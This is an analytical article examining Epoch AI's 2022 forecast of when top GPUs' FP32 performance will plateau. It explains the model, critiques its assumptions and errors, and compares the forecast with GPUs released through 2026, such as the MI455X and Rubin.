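# Epoch's 2022 GPU performance forecast and how it has held up

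## What Epoch forecast in 2022, and why

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts how fast graphics processors (GPUs) can get before their transistors stop shrinking. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu published it in 2022 for Epoch, a research group that studies the computing power, data and money behind artificial intelligence (AI). A GPU does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first ones to draw images for games, but neural networks need much the same arithmetic, and developers train most large AI models on GPUs or similar chips.

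Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted trends to 1,948 GPUs from the years 2006 to 2021, most of them, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, not chips in common use for training AI. Two features accounted for nearly all the progress: the size of the transistors and the number of cores, the small arithmetic units that work in parallel. The authors then simulated how far each feature could still go. For top GPUs, the fastest of their date, the result comes to five claims that anyone can check against later chips:

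- Performance doubles every 2.69 years.
- Transistors stop shrinking around 2030, the median of the simulated dates. This is the first limit.
- Around 2033, again a median, designers can no longer make a core out of fewer transistors. This is the second limit, and growth ends there.
- The plateau begins at some date between 2027 and 2035.
- A top GPU then performs between 1e14 and 1e15 operations per second, that is, between a hundred trillion and a thousand trillion. This range is the ceiling.

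The claims are consistent with each other. A doubling every 2.69 years means growth of about 29% a year, or tenfold in just under nine years. The top of the range for the ceiling is ten times the bottom, so it would take about nine years to get from one to the other at that rate, which is close to the eight-year window for the plateau. The doubling time can be checked against new chips as soon as they come out, but a plateau that begins in 2035 would take some years after that to recognise.

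All five hold only for GPUs built, like today's, from field-effect transistors (silicon switches in which a voltage on a "gate" turns a current on or off). Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left out quantum computers, brain-like computers, and chips with stacked layers of transistors.

### What the figures count

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. On each tick of its clock, a core can multiply two numbers and add a third, which makers count as two operations. A chip's theoretical peak is therefore the number of cores times the clock rate times two. A chip with 10,000 cores running at 1.5 billion ticks per second has a peak of 3e13 FLOP/s, and at the same clock rate it would need about 333,000 cores to reach 1e15. Clock rates have barely risen for years, so the forecast depends largely on the number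 of cores. Real programs fall short of the peak because cores spend part of their time waiting for data.

The count also depends on the number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits. Much AI work now uses 16 bits or fewer, and recent GPUs have tensor cores for it. These units do only matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in a neural network, and they do it many times faster than the ordinary cores. Epoch AI forecast the FP32 vector rate, which is FP32 performance without tensor cores. This rate is usually far lower than the headline figure in an advertisement for an AI chip.

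Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that GPUs would stay roughly the same size. They remarked that a GPU ten times the size could hold ten times the cores without better transistors. A GPU's cores sit on a die, a single piece of silicon. Manufacturing equipment limits how large a die can be, so makers of the newest GPUs join several dies in one package.

### Why "3 nm" is not a length

Epoch used process size as its measure of transistor size. This is the "7 nm" or "3 nm" that chipmakers use to name a manufacturing generation. According to Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, until the mid-1990s this number matched the gate length, the distance that current crosses inside a transistor when it is on. Each generation made features 30% smaller in both directions, which halved their area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and so doubled the number of transistors that fit.

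Then the generation names stopped matching gate lengths. Chipmakers shrank gates faster than everything else, and the "130 nm" generation had gates of 70 nm. Later, leaking current forced them to shrink gates more slowly and to change the transistor's shape. In 2011 Intel moved to FinFETs, in which the current runs through a thin upright fin with the gate around three sides. Its "22 nm" chips had gates 26 nm long and fins 8 nm wide. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's technology roadmap, told Moore that by then the number had "absolutely no meaning". The names also aren't comparable between chipmakers. Intel's "10 nm" corresponds in density to TSMC's and Samsung's "7 nm", according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*.

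A more useful length is the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, because it sets how closely transistors can be packed. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) reports that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has disclosed a gate pitch of 48 nm for the version of its "3 nm" process that most customers use, and 45 nm for an earlier version. The finest wires in the more widely used version repeat every 23 nm. Laptop Mag's *Moore's law isn't dead* puts the gate length of "3 nm" chips at 16 to 18 nm without giving a source. The figure is plausible because *Negative Capacitance Enables FinFET Scaling Beyond 3nm Node* (2020) reproduces a table from the 2018 industry roadmap with a target of 16 nm for that generation, with fins 6 nm wide, and SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* gives about 16 nm as the practical minimum for any FinFET.

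The names of chip processes now correspond only loosely to physical lengths. Intel's 18A process is in the "2 nm" class, but its gate pitch is 50 nm, the same as in the older Intel 4 and Intel 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*. Intel instead increased density by cutting the height of its high-performance cells, the standard blocks of transistors from which designers assemble a chip, from 240 to 180 nm, so the same circuit takes up a quarter less area.

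Gate pitch shrinks slowly because it is made up of several parts, each of which is hard to narrow. Jones (2023), in *IEDM 2022*, divides it into the gate itself, the metal contact beside it and the insulating spacers between gate and contact. A gate that is too short leaks current, a thin spacer stores unwanted charge, and a narrow contact resists the current. Shortening the gate alone does little to reduce the pitch. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel researchers have made silicon transistors with gates of only 6 nm, but at a pitch of 45 nm. A 2024 analysis on SemiWiki put pitches at the time at about 50 nm and estimated that materials a few atoms thick could allow about 30 nm, probably in the mid to late 2030s.

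Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew this. In an appendix, they call process size a "made-up term", but they kept it because their data listed nothing better and because it had historically shrunk along with the smallest real dimension of the transistor. The smallest value at which they let the trend stop, 0.7 nm, is a physical measurement, however. It is the width of a fin in a 2020 laboratory prototype.

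### The price study of June 2022

Interest in GPU trends came largely from people who wanted to forecast AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report, known as the biological anchors report, on when it might become affordable to train an AI that transforms the economy. Her forecast depended on how fast computing gets cheaper. She assumed that price-performance, the FLOP/s one can buy per dollar, would be doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025.

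The evidence for any such number was thin. For GPUs in FP32, the Median Group estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years in 2018, and Asya Bergal estimated 4.4 years in 2019. Over a decade, computing would become a hundred times cheaper at the first rate and about five times cheaper at the second. That difference could shift an AI forecast by many years.

Epoch AI tried to narrow the range with more data in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, published in June 2022. It merged two existing collections, removed duplicates, and dropped everything from before 2006, when makers seldom reported a comparable peak performance figure. That left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Epoch also found errors in the Median Group's estimates, which the group then corrected. The table gives the FP32 doubling times in years, with 95% confidence intervals.

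| GPUs | Number of models | FLOP/s per dollar | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 2.31 (2.14–2.51) |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 2.00 (1.69–2.43) |
| Top GPU of each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 2.69 (2.40–3.30) |

The 2.69-year figure from the later forecast already appears in the bottom row. Epoch's overall figure for price-performance, about 2.5 years, agreed with Cotra's assumption, and Epoch considered anything below two years or above three implausible. It gave little weight to the faster trend among machine-learning GPUs because the difference was not statistically significant. Laboratories with growing budgets may also have bought higher-end models, in which case the trend reflects changes in what they bought more than improvements in hardware.

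Epoch also looked at 16-bit performance and found that 16-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.30 years. It concluded that it could work with FP32 alone, where it had the most data, and this decision had consequences later. Only 91 GPUs had both a price and a 16-bit figure, and the confidence interval for the doubling time ran from 1.69 to 3.62 years, so the data were also consistent with a considerably faster 16-bit trend.

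Epoch AI described past trends in this study, made no projection, and said a second piece would cover predictions. A fitted doubling time doesn't show when a trend will end, so anyone extending the line into the 2030s had to decide where it would stop. Epoch estimated that point in its forecast.

### Other forecasts of the time

Even before any plateau, Epoch forecast much slower growth than Huang's law, the most famous claim about GPUs. The law is named after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had spoken of a 25-fold improvement every five years, which implies a doubling every 1.08 years. Over eight years, performance would grow about 170-fold at that rate, and about 8-fold at Epoch's doubling time of 2.69 years. Epoch AI acknowledged that Huang's law can be read in several ways, but found that this version strongly overstated progress in GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

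Epoch was not alone in expecting shrinking to end. It quotes the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, compiled by engineers from across the chip industry, which expected the smallest printable dimensions to stop falling around 2028, two years before Epoch's first limit. The roadmap's date had changed, however. An earlier white paper from the same project had put the end of traditional scaling at about 2024, as Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported, and Gargini later told Moore to expect the limit of lithography, the printing of circuits with light, around 2029.

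The roadmap and the forecast also put the end of the trend at similar dates, but for different reasons. The roadmap's engineers expected gates to stop shrinking at a length of about 12 nm, which is far larger than an atom. In their 2018 targets this happens at the "1.5 nm" generation, and 1.5 nm is also the median of the limits that Epoch drew for process size. Epoch, however, treated the label as if it were a physical length.

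People disagreed more about what would happen after that. Gargini's answer was to stack transistors in layers. Veedrac, a pseudonymous essayist whom Epoch AI cites, argued in 2021 that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works without too much extra wiring and power. If density doubled about every 2.4 years, as Epoch's trend implies (process size halves every 4.76 years), it would rise 20-fold by about 2031 and 100-fold by about 2037. The pessimistic end of Veedrac's range is close to Epoch's first limit. Most of the disagreement is about stacking, which Epoch left out.

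Intel executive Ann Kelleher was more optimistic about performance, projecting in 2022 that chips would reach 1e15 FLOP/s around 2030. That is the upper end of Epoch's ceiling, reached about three years before Epoch's median date for the end of growth. However, Epoch cites the projection without a number format, and 1e15 FLOP/s is much easier to reach with tensor cores and short formats than in FP32.

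Cotra's report also set a ceiling, but a much higher one, with the price of computation levelling off after a million-fold improvement on 2020. By comparison, top GPUs would improve about 22-fold from 2021 to 2033 if their performance doubled every 2.69 years. The two figures measure different things, because Cotra also counted specialised hardware and cheaper production. But if Epoch was right about GPUs, nearly all of Cotra's million-fold gain had to come from something other than smaller transistors and more cores.

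Hobbhahn and Besiroglu converted their ceiling into operations per dollar, but they made a mistake. They give 1e22 to 1e23 operations per dollar for a GPU used for three years. That is the total number of operations a GPU at the ceiling would perform in three years, or about 95 million seconds, so it is the number per dollar only if the GPU costs one dollar. At a price of $10,000, the ceiling would be 1e18 to 1e19 operations per dollar.

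## How the model reaches its ceiling

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu built their forecast from two models. The performance model relates a GPU's FP32 vector rate to its features, such as the number of cores. The feature model extends each feature's historical trend until it reaches a limit. The ceiling is the FP32 rate the performance model gives when every feature is at its limit.

### From 21 features to two

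Epoch's data build on *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), which covers 4,031 processors, including 1,929 GPUs, that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since 2000. The specifications came from the manufacturers and the websites TechPowerUp and WikiChip. If a board has several GPU chips, the dataset describes only one chip, but it counts several chips in one package as a single chip.

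Out of about 150 recorded features, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu picked 21 that might predict performance. They dropped five that correlated only weakly with FLOP/s, then seven that had no steady trend over time. They dropped three more that had no causal role of their own, such as the number of transistors, which is a consequence of transistor size. Six features remained: number of cores, process size, clock rate, memory size, memory clock rate and memory bandwidth.

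Two measures helped in choosing among combinations of these six features. R-squared is the share of the variation in performance that a model reproduces, so 1 is a perfect fit. Adding a feature never lowers it, even if the feature is useless. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), for which lower values are better, corrects for this by penalizing each additional coefficient. It equals k ln(n) − 2 ln(L), where k is the number of fitted coefficients, n is the number of GPUs, and L is the likelihood of the data under the model.

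| Features in the model | R-squared | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 0.475 | 1,343 |
| Process size | 0.508 | 2,708 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.802 | 755 |
| Cores | 0.936 | −1,281 |
| Cores and clock rate | 0.947 | −1,218 |
| Cores and process size | 0.950 | −1,753 |
| All six | 0.968 | −1,665 |

Cores alone account for 94% of the variation, because makers calculate theoretical peak from cores and clock rate, and clock rates differ much less than core counts. Even with clock rate added, the fit falls short of the near-perfect one this calculation implies. One likely reason is that the 2019 dataset records base frequency, whereas Nvidia calculates its peak figures from the higher boost clock, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out. Process size probably helps the model by acting as a proxy for the true clock rate, because with the number of cores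 fixed, smaller transistors can raise the theoretical peak only by letting the chip run faster.

Epoch AI chose cores and process size, which had the lowest BIC. That score isn't comparable with the six-feature model's, because the two models were fitted to samples of different sizes. Many GPUs in the data have no recorded clock rate, so a model that includes it could use only about half of them. The effect is visible in the table, where process size fits better than clock rate but has twice the BIC, which could not happen on the same data. If both models had been fitted to the same GPUs, the six-feature model would probably have had the lower BIC.

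The choice is still reasonable for a forecast. The gain in r-squared is small, and memory can slow a real program but does not affect theoretical peak performance. The six features also correlate strongly with one another, so adding more of them makes each coefficient less certain.

### The fitted equation

The performance model that Epoch AI fitted is:

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.0674 + 0.9186 × log10(cores) − 0.3970 × log10(process size in nm)

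Increasing the number of cores tenfold multiplies performance by about 8.3 (10 to the power 0.9186). Halving the process size with the same number of cores increases performance by about 32%.

Nvidia's A100, a 2020 GPU for data centres, has 6,912 cores and is made on a "7 nm" process. The base-10 logarithms of those two numbers are 3.840 and 0.845, so the equation gives a log performance of 10.0674 + 3.527 − 0.336 = 13.259, or 18 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia rates the chip at 19.5 trillion, about 7% more.

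The feature model consists of two trends over time:

log10(cores) = 0.1113 × year − 221.6495

log10(process size in nm) = 128.8780 − 0.0633 × year

Multiplying each slope by its coefficient in the performance model and adding the products gives the overall growth rate: 0.9186 × 0.1113 + 0.3970 × 0.0633 = 0.127. Performance rises by 0.127 orders of magnitude (34%) a year and doubles about every 2.4 years. This is the trend for GPUs in general, and it agrees with the 2.34 years that Epoch reports for the median GPU.

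Cores contribute four-fifths of that growth, but designers could fit more cores on a chip largely because transistors shrank, so shrinking matters more than this split suggests. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu warn against reading the coefficients as causes. Release date accounts for 88% of the variation in process size but only 41% of the variation in the number of cores, since makers sell small, cheap GPUs and large, expensive ones at the same time.

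### Where shrinking stops

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu drew the smallest process size from a shifted log-normal distribution. Each draw equals 0.5 nm plus e raised to a random power, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The median is 1.5 nm, and 90% of draws fall between 0.9 and 2.8 nm. They call 0.7 nm a hard boundary, although the formula allows any value above 0.5 nm and only about one draw in 1,500 falls below 0.7 nm.

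The limit drawn for process size has a large effect on when shrinking ends. Process size halves every 4.76 years, so a limit of 3 nm would end shrinking nearly five years earlier than a limit of 1.5 nm, and a limit of 0.7 nm would end it about five years later.

The distribution is based on five published estimates, which concern three different parts of a transistor. For gate length, a 2010 paper gives 3 nm, and a 2012 paper on a single-atom transistor gives about 0.5 nm, the spacing of the silicon crystal. The two estimates for fin width are 0.7 nm and slightly less. The last estimate, 1.3 nm, is for the thickness of the insulating oxide under the gate. An oxide layer can be a few atoms thick in a transistor dozens of nanometres across, so these estimates can't all be limits on the same quantity, and none of them is a limit on a process name.

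### Where adding cores stops

Once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of a given size holds a fixed number of them. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors for each. To gauge how far this could go, Epoch AI divided a chip's total transistor count by its number of cores. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, according to TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, which works out to 7.8 million per core.

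That total includes memory, tensor cores and everything else on the chip, so the ratio depends on what a GPU is for. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that the A100's chip has 32 separate cores for 64-bit numbers in each block, while the GA102, another Nvidia chip of the same generation, has 2. A designer who cared only about the FP32 vector rate could leave out most such extras.

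The number of transistors per core ranged from 600,000 to 40 million across the dataset, and from 2.6 to 12 million among GPUs used in large machine-learning experiments. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu put the lower limit between the two minimums. They used another log-normal distribution, with a median of 1.35 million and 90% of its probability between 0.6 and 3.1 million. The distribution reflects their judgement of how simple a useful core can be, rather than a physical limit, and they concede that designers might go below the historical minimum once there is no other way to add cores.

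### A thousand simulated paths

For top GPUs, Epoch AI replaced the ordinary trend lines with quantile regressions. A 90th-percentile line, for example, has 90% of the data points below it instead of running through the middle of them. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the 5th-percentile line for process size, because smaller is better. For cores, they fitted lines at the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles. The four lines had different slopes, and they had no good reason to prefer one, so they picked among them at random.

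Each run of the simulation draws one of these core trends, one smallest process size and one minimum number of transistors per core. It then projects process size and the number of cores forward and enters them into the performance model. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the simulation 1,000 times. Every performance path has two kinks, one where transistors stop shrinking and one where the number of cores stops growing, and is flat after the second.

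Growth slows only slightly at the first kink, when transistors stop shrinking, because the model assumes that the number of cores keeps growing at its historical rate until it reaches its own limit. With the coefficients for GPUs in general, the doubling time lengthens from 2.4 to 2.9 years. Nearly all the slowdown comes at the second kink, around 2033 for top GPUs, so the model does not predict a gradual slowdown noticeable in the 2020s.

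The height of the ceiling is harder to reproduce. Under the fitted equation, a 1.5 nm GPU needs about 23,000 cores to reach 1e14 FLOP/s and 280,000 to reach 1e15. At 1.35 million transistors per core, those chips would have about 31 billion and 380 billion transistors. The A100 already had more than the lower figure in 2020. Epoch AI also reports that transistor counts doubled every 2.68 years. Ten more years at that rate would take a chip like the A100 to about 700 billion transistors, enough for 530,000 cores and 1.8e15 FLOP/s. So by the model's median assumptions, the best GPUs should end up somewhat above the ceiling.

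Hobbhahn and Besiroglu don't say how the simulation calculates the number of transistors on a chip. The figures would make sense if it used the trend for all GPUs, which was at only about 2,000 cores in 2021.

### Why the median GPU ends up faster

The same step may explain the odd result that the median GPU ends up faster than the best one in the forecast, although both face the same limits. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the simulation for the median GPU, it reached its limits later, around 2034 and 2039, but levelled off at 3e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s.

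Epoch calls this result counterintuitive and attributes it to the median GPU's faster growth, with performance doubling every 2.34 years, compared with every 2.69 years for the top GPU. Its best guess is that top chips have already become harder to improve while ordinary ones are still catching up. Epoch therefore trusts the forecast for top GPUs more and considers the median forecast too high.

The explanation is incomplete, because faster growth gets a GPU to a limit sooner without raising the limit. The ceiling would have to depend on the date, and it does if the number of transistors keeps rising until shrinking stops. Top GPUs reach the smallest transistors four years before median ones, and at Epoch's rate the number of transistors grows by a factor of 2.8 in four years. The middles of the two performance ranges differ by a factor of about four, so this would account for much of the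 gap. It would also mean that the ceiling for top GPUs is too low, not just that the median one is too high.

In another variant, Epoch AI used a separate trend for FinFETs. FinFETs had shrunk faster than older transistors, so this variant reached the limits earlier. But the data contained few GPUs with FinFETs, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treated the result as only mild evidence.

### The missing price

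Epoch's figure of 1e22 to 1e23 operations per dollar is inflated because it leaves out the price of the GPU. An A100 running at its theoretical peak for three years performs about 1.8e21 operations. If it cost $10,000, that would be 1.8e17 operations per dollar, and reaching 1e22 would take a 54,000-fold improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that price-performance for top GPUs doubles every 2.95 years. At that rate, the improvement would take about 46 years, compared with 13 in the model.

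One of the authors later told a reader that they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found future prices too hard to estimate. Epoch AI notes that owners may keep GPUs for longer than three years once new ones stop improving. Using a GPU for ten years instead of three would yield about three times as many operations per dollar, which is far less than the missing factor.

### Objections and replies

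One reader thought the biggest improvement would be to replace process size with transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area. Unlike a process name, transistor density is a physical quantity. WikiChip's *Transistor Density* describes it as an average for a whole chip. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu keep process size because of the historical correlation and because other dimensions may keep shrinking after the smallest one has stopped.

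Epoch's own growth rates support the reader. If process size were a length that halved every 4.76 years, the area of a transistor would halve every 2.38 years. (Epoch gives 3.23 years, which must be a mistake, since squaring a quantity cuts its halving time in half.) Transistor counts doubled more slowly than that, every 2.68 years, so dies should have shrunk slightly, but the average die roughly doubled in area over a decade. It held thirteen times as many transistors on twice the area, so density rose six- to sevenfold in ten years, while the process names imply about an eighteenfold rise.

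The names have since drifted further from density. In *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a follow-up to the 2021 essay that Epoch cited, Veedrac reports that TSMC's "3 nm" generation improved the density of the densest chips by only about 35%. Taken literally, going from "5 nm" to "3 nm" would multiply density by 2.8. Veedrac also found that the industry roadmap had delayed printing lines at a half-pitch of 8 nm (half the distance from one line to the next) from 2028 to 2033. According to the roadmap, this is partly because chipmakers have found other ways to save space. For example, moving the power wiring to the back of the chip makes each cell smaller without shrinking any critical dimension. A limit on process size can't represent such gains.

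The forecast also leaves out growth in die size, for which Epoch AI gives three reasons. The first is that larger dies result from having more cores, which the model already counts. This relies on the mistaken figure of 3.23 years, because transistor area, judged by process names, halved faster than the number of cores doubled. The second is Pollack's rule, by which a die ten times larger would be only about three times faster (the square root of ten). But Pollack's rule describes what happens when designers make a single core more complex. Adding more cores raises theoretical peak performance almost in proportion, and Epoch's own equation gives a factor of 8.3. The third reason is better. A larger GPU costs more, so it does not necessarily deliver more computing per dollar. That supports leaving die growth out of a forecast of price-performance, but the ceiling is a forecast of performance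 per GPU.

Stacking transistors in layers could raise the ceiling too. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu reply that the industry has invested so much in today's methods that any alternative would need much time and money to catch up, and that small transistors would remain valuable in a stacked chip. These are reasons to expect a delay, but they don't show that stacking would fail. Veedrac wrote in the follow-up that stacking was still too speculative to judge.

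Heat works in the opposite direction. A GPU in the middle of the ceiling's range would perform about 16 times as many operations per second as an A100, and would need about 16 times the power unless each operation took less energy. The model has no term for power or heat, though Epoch AI says that some of the published size limits already allow for heat. One of the authors added in the online discussion that most estimates based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, gave similar results to the size limits, and that they had looked into cooling but found no consensus. Epoch addressed energy again in a separate 2023 paper.

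When asked what the forecast meant for predictions about AI, the author wrote that the model describes one type of GPU, which engineers would probably modify or replace once they could no longer shrink transistors. The author therefore expected progress in the next decade to "just slow down a bit", a less stark outlook than the flat lines in the charts.

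## GPUs released since the forecast

Epoch's data stop in 2021, and AMD and Nvidia have each released several generations of GPUs since. These chips can test the forecast's pace, the lower end of its predicted ceiling and how its model works. They can't yet test the plateau, which the forecast puts in 2027 at the earliest.

The table lists the main GPUs released since the forecast, with two chips from 2020 for comparison. Rates are in trillions of FLOP/s. "Compute dies" leaves out dies that hold only cache or connections.

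| GPU | Release | Process | Transistors (billions) | Compute dies | Cores | FP32 vector rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | May 2020 | 7 nm | 54 | 1 | 6,912 | 19.5 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 8 nm | 28 | 1 | 10,496 | 35.6 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5 nm | 76 | 1 | 16,384 | 82.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | March 2023 | 5 nm | 80 | 1 | 16,896 | 67 |
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | 5 and 6 nm | 153 | 8 | 19,456 | 163.4 |
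| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 5 nm | 208 | 2 | 18,944 | 75 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 5 nm | 92 | 1 | 21,760 | 104.8 |
| AMD MI355X | June 2025 | 3 and 6 nm | 185 | 8 | 16,384 | 157.3 |
| AMD MI455X | 23 July 2026 | 2 and 3 nm | 320 | 8 | 32,768 | 315 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Autumn 2026 | 3 nm | 336 | 2 | 28,672 | 130 |

The rates come from the manufacturers, including AMD's 315 trillion for the MI455X and Nvidia's 130 trillion for Rubin. Nvidia first estimated 60 trillion for the H100 and now lists 67 trillion on its product page. Nvidia's chips from 2022 to 2025 use variants of a TSMC process called 4N, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* classifies as 5 nm.

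The core counts of the two newest chips are less certain. Nvidia says Rubin has 224 blocks of cores but doesn't say how many cores are in each, so the table's figure is based on an assumed 128 per block, as in the H100. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026) describes 256 blocks, each with four 32-lane units, for a total of 32,768 lanes.

No GPU on sale has a higher FP32 vector rate than the MI455X. In mid-November, Peddie's *AMD and Rubin demand careful comparisons* (2026) still described buyers as choosing between the MI455X and Rubin. The MI430X, a related chip for scientific computing, could come close, but AMD doesn't expect it until 2027. AMD's announcement gave only one performance figure, 288 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, according to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*.

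### The pace so far

How well the forecast has done depends on which 2020 GPU one starts from. Doubling the A100's rate every 2.69 years from May 2020 gives 96 trillion operations per second by July 2026. The same growth from the RTX 3090, a gaming card, gives 160 trillion. Rubin is 35% above the A100 projection and 19% below the RTX 3090 projection. The MI455X is 3.3 times the A100 projection and twice the RTX 3090 projection.

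The RTX 3090 is a fairer starting point than the A100, because the 2.69-year figure describes the fastest GPUs at each date and the A100 was the fastest in FP32 for only four months. Nvidia had used much of the A100's silicon for tensor cores and 64-bit arithmetic.

The MI455X is above the RTX 3090's line because each of its cores can start two multiply-and-adds per clock cycle, provided the program supplies a suitable pair, while a core in an Nvidia GPU starts one. Chips and Cheese puts the result at 512 operations per block per cycle, and 256 blocks at 2.4 billion cycles per second give the 315 trillion. If each core started only one multiply-and-add per cycle, the MI455X would reach 157 trillion, 2% below the RTX 3090's line.

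AMD's figure is still a legitimate theoretical peak, which is what Epoch forecast. But real programs can't always find such pairs, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* reports that AMD expects real performance to be well below the peak figures.

The same complication affects AMD's older chips. *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture* (Smith and Alla, 2024) lists the 2021 MI250X at 47.9 trillion operations per second, with a footnote that this excludes "packed" instructions, which handle two numbers at once. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI400 Accelerator Doubles Compute* lists the same chip at 95.7 trillion, which includes them. Between the MI250X and the MI455X, AMD's rate doubled every 1.7 years if measured from the lower figure, or every 2.7 years if measured from the higher one. The higher figure and the MI455X's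 rating both count four operations per core per tick.

Nvidia's gaming cards improved at almost the same pace. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, performance rose 2.9-fold in 4.35 years, doubling every 2.8 years. The RTX 4090 was 2.3 times as fast as the RTX 3090, but the RTX 5090 was only 27% faster than the RTX 4090. A growth rate calculated from two chips therefore depends a good deal on where they fall in the product cycle.

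Rubin roughly fits the forecast. Its performance implies a doubling time of 2.3 years when measured from the A100 and 3.2 years from the RTX 3090, while Epoch's 95% confidence interval ran from 2.40 to 3.30 years. The forecast doubling time of 2.69 years has held up well in comparisons that count operations the same way for both chips. The only clear evidence of faster growth comes from comparing AMD's doubled rate with chips whose operations are counted the ordinary way.

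### Past the lower edge of the ceiling

The MI300X, which AMD launched in December 2023, was the first GPU from AMD, Intel or Nvidia rated above 100 trillion FLOP/s. AMD's launch release, which ASBIS reposted as *AMD Delivers Leadership Portfolio of Data Center AI Solutions*, lists 163.4 trillion FLOP/s at a clock rate of 2.1 GHz. The MI300A, which combines a smaller GPU with CPU cores, launched at the same time with a rating of 122.6 trillion FLOP/s, according to AMD.

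The RTX 3090's line crosses 100 trillion FLOP/s in September 2024, so the MI300X passed that level nine or ten months early. Half of the MI300X's rating also comes from the second multiply-and-add. Without that, it would reach 82 trillion FLOP/s, and the RTX 5090 would have been the first GPU to pass 100 trillion, four months late.

The fact that top GPUs passed 1e14 in 2023 does not contradict the forecast. The ceiling is a range of levels at which growth might end, and GPUs would have to pass the lower levels to reach the higher ones. The early crossing is also unsurprising, because the A100 already had more transistors than the model requires at the bottom of the range.

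The newer chips narrow the forecast range of 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s. The MI455X's 315 trillion FLOP/s is almost exactly halfway through that range on a logarithmic scale, so growth can't end in the lower half unless future top GPUs get slower in FP32. The top of the range is still 3.2 times higher than any chip's rating.

Epoch's forecast assumes that GPUs stay roughly the same size, which weakens even this conclusion because the MI455X combines many dies. Among the single-die GPUs in the table, only the RTX 5090 exceeds 1e14, by 5%. One could reasonably argue that large packages violate the size assumption and so don't show that the original range was too low.

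### Where the equation goes wrong

Epoch's equation predicts performance from the number of cores and the process size. For recent GPUs its answers are much too low:

| GPU | Equation (trillion FLOP/s) | Maker's rating | Clock rate implied by the equation (GHz) | Clock rate implied by the rating (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 47 | 67 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| RTX 5090 | 60 | 105 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Rubin | 94 | 130 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

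Rated performance exceeds the equation's results by 42% for the H100, 76% for the RTX 5090 and 38% for Rubin. On an Nvidia chip with a given number of cores, only clock rate can explain the gap. The last two columns come from dividing each performance figure by twice the number of cores.

Epoch AI left clock rate out of its forecast partly because it had "only marginally increased or plateaued" for many years. Clock rate then rose about 40% in one generation, from a maximum of 1.41 GHz on the A100 to the 1.98 GHz implied by the H100's final rating. Nvidia attributes part of the increase to the newer TSMC process.

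The equation's coefficient for cores adds to the error. Doubling the number of cores at a fixed clock rate doubles the theoretical peak, but the equation gives only an 89% increase, plausibly because the larger GPUs in Epoch's data tended to run at lower clock rates. The RTX 5090 has nearly 22,000 cores and runs at 2.4 GHz, so the smaller increase doesn't fit it.

The gap is even larger for the MI455X. For a 2 nm chip with 32,768 cores, the equation predicts 125 trillion FLOP/s, and AMD's rating is 2.5 times that. The second multiply-and-add accounts for a factor of two, and the higher clock rate accounts for the remaining 26%.

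These errors show that performance grew at about the forecast pace, but from a different mix of causes than the forecast assumed. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, the number of cores rose 2.1-fold and the clock rate 1.4-fold. At Epoch's historical rate for GPUs in general, the number of cores alone would have tripled. Higher clock rates made up for the shortfall in cores, but the model includes no trend for estimating how long they can continue to do so.

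### More transistors for each core

In Epoch's model, the number of transistors per core matters most after shrinking stops, when designers have to economise. Before that it should stay roughly constant, because the historical doubling times for transistors and cores are almost the same, at 2.68 and 2.70 years. On Nvidia's data-centre chips it has instead swung widely:

- A100: 7.8 million transistors per core
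- H100: 4.7 million
- B200: 11.0 million
- Rubin: 11.7 million

The number of transistors per FP32 core fell from the A100 to the H100 because Nvidia doubled the cores in each block from 64 to 128 and raised the number of blocks by only 22%. The ratio then more than doubled from the H100 to the B200. It has stayed lower in gaming chips, with 4.2 million for the RTX 5090 compared with 9.8 million for the MI455X.

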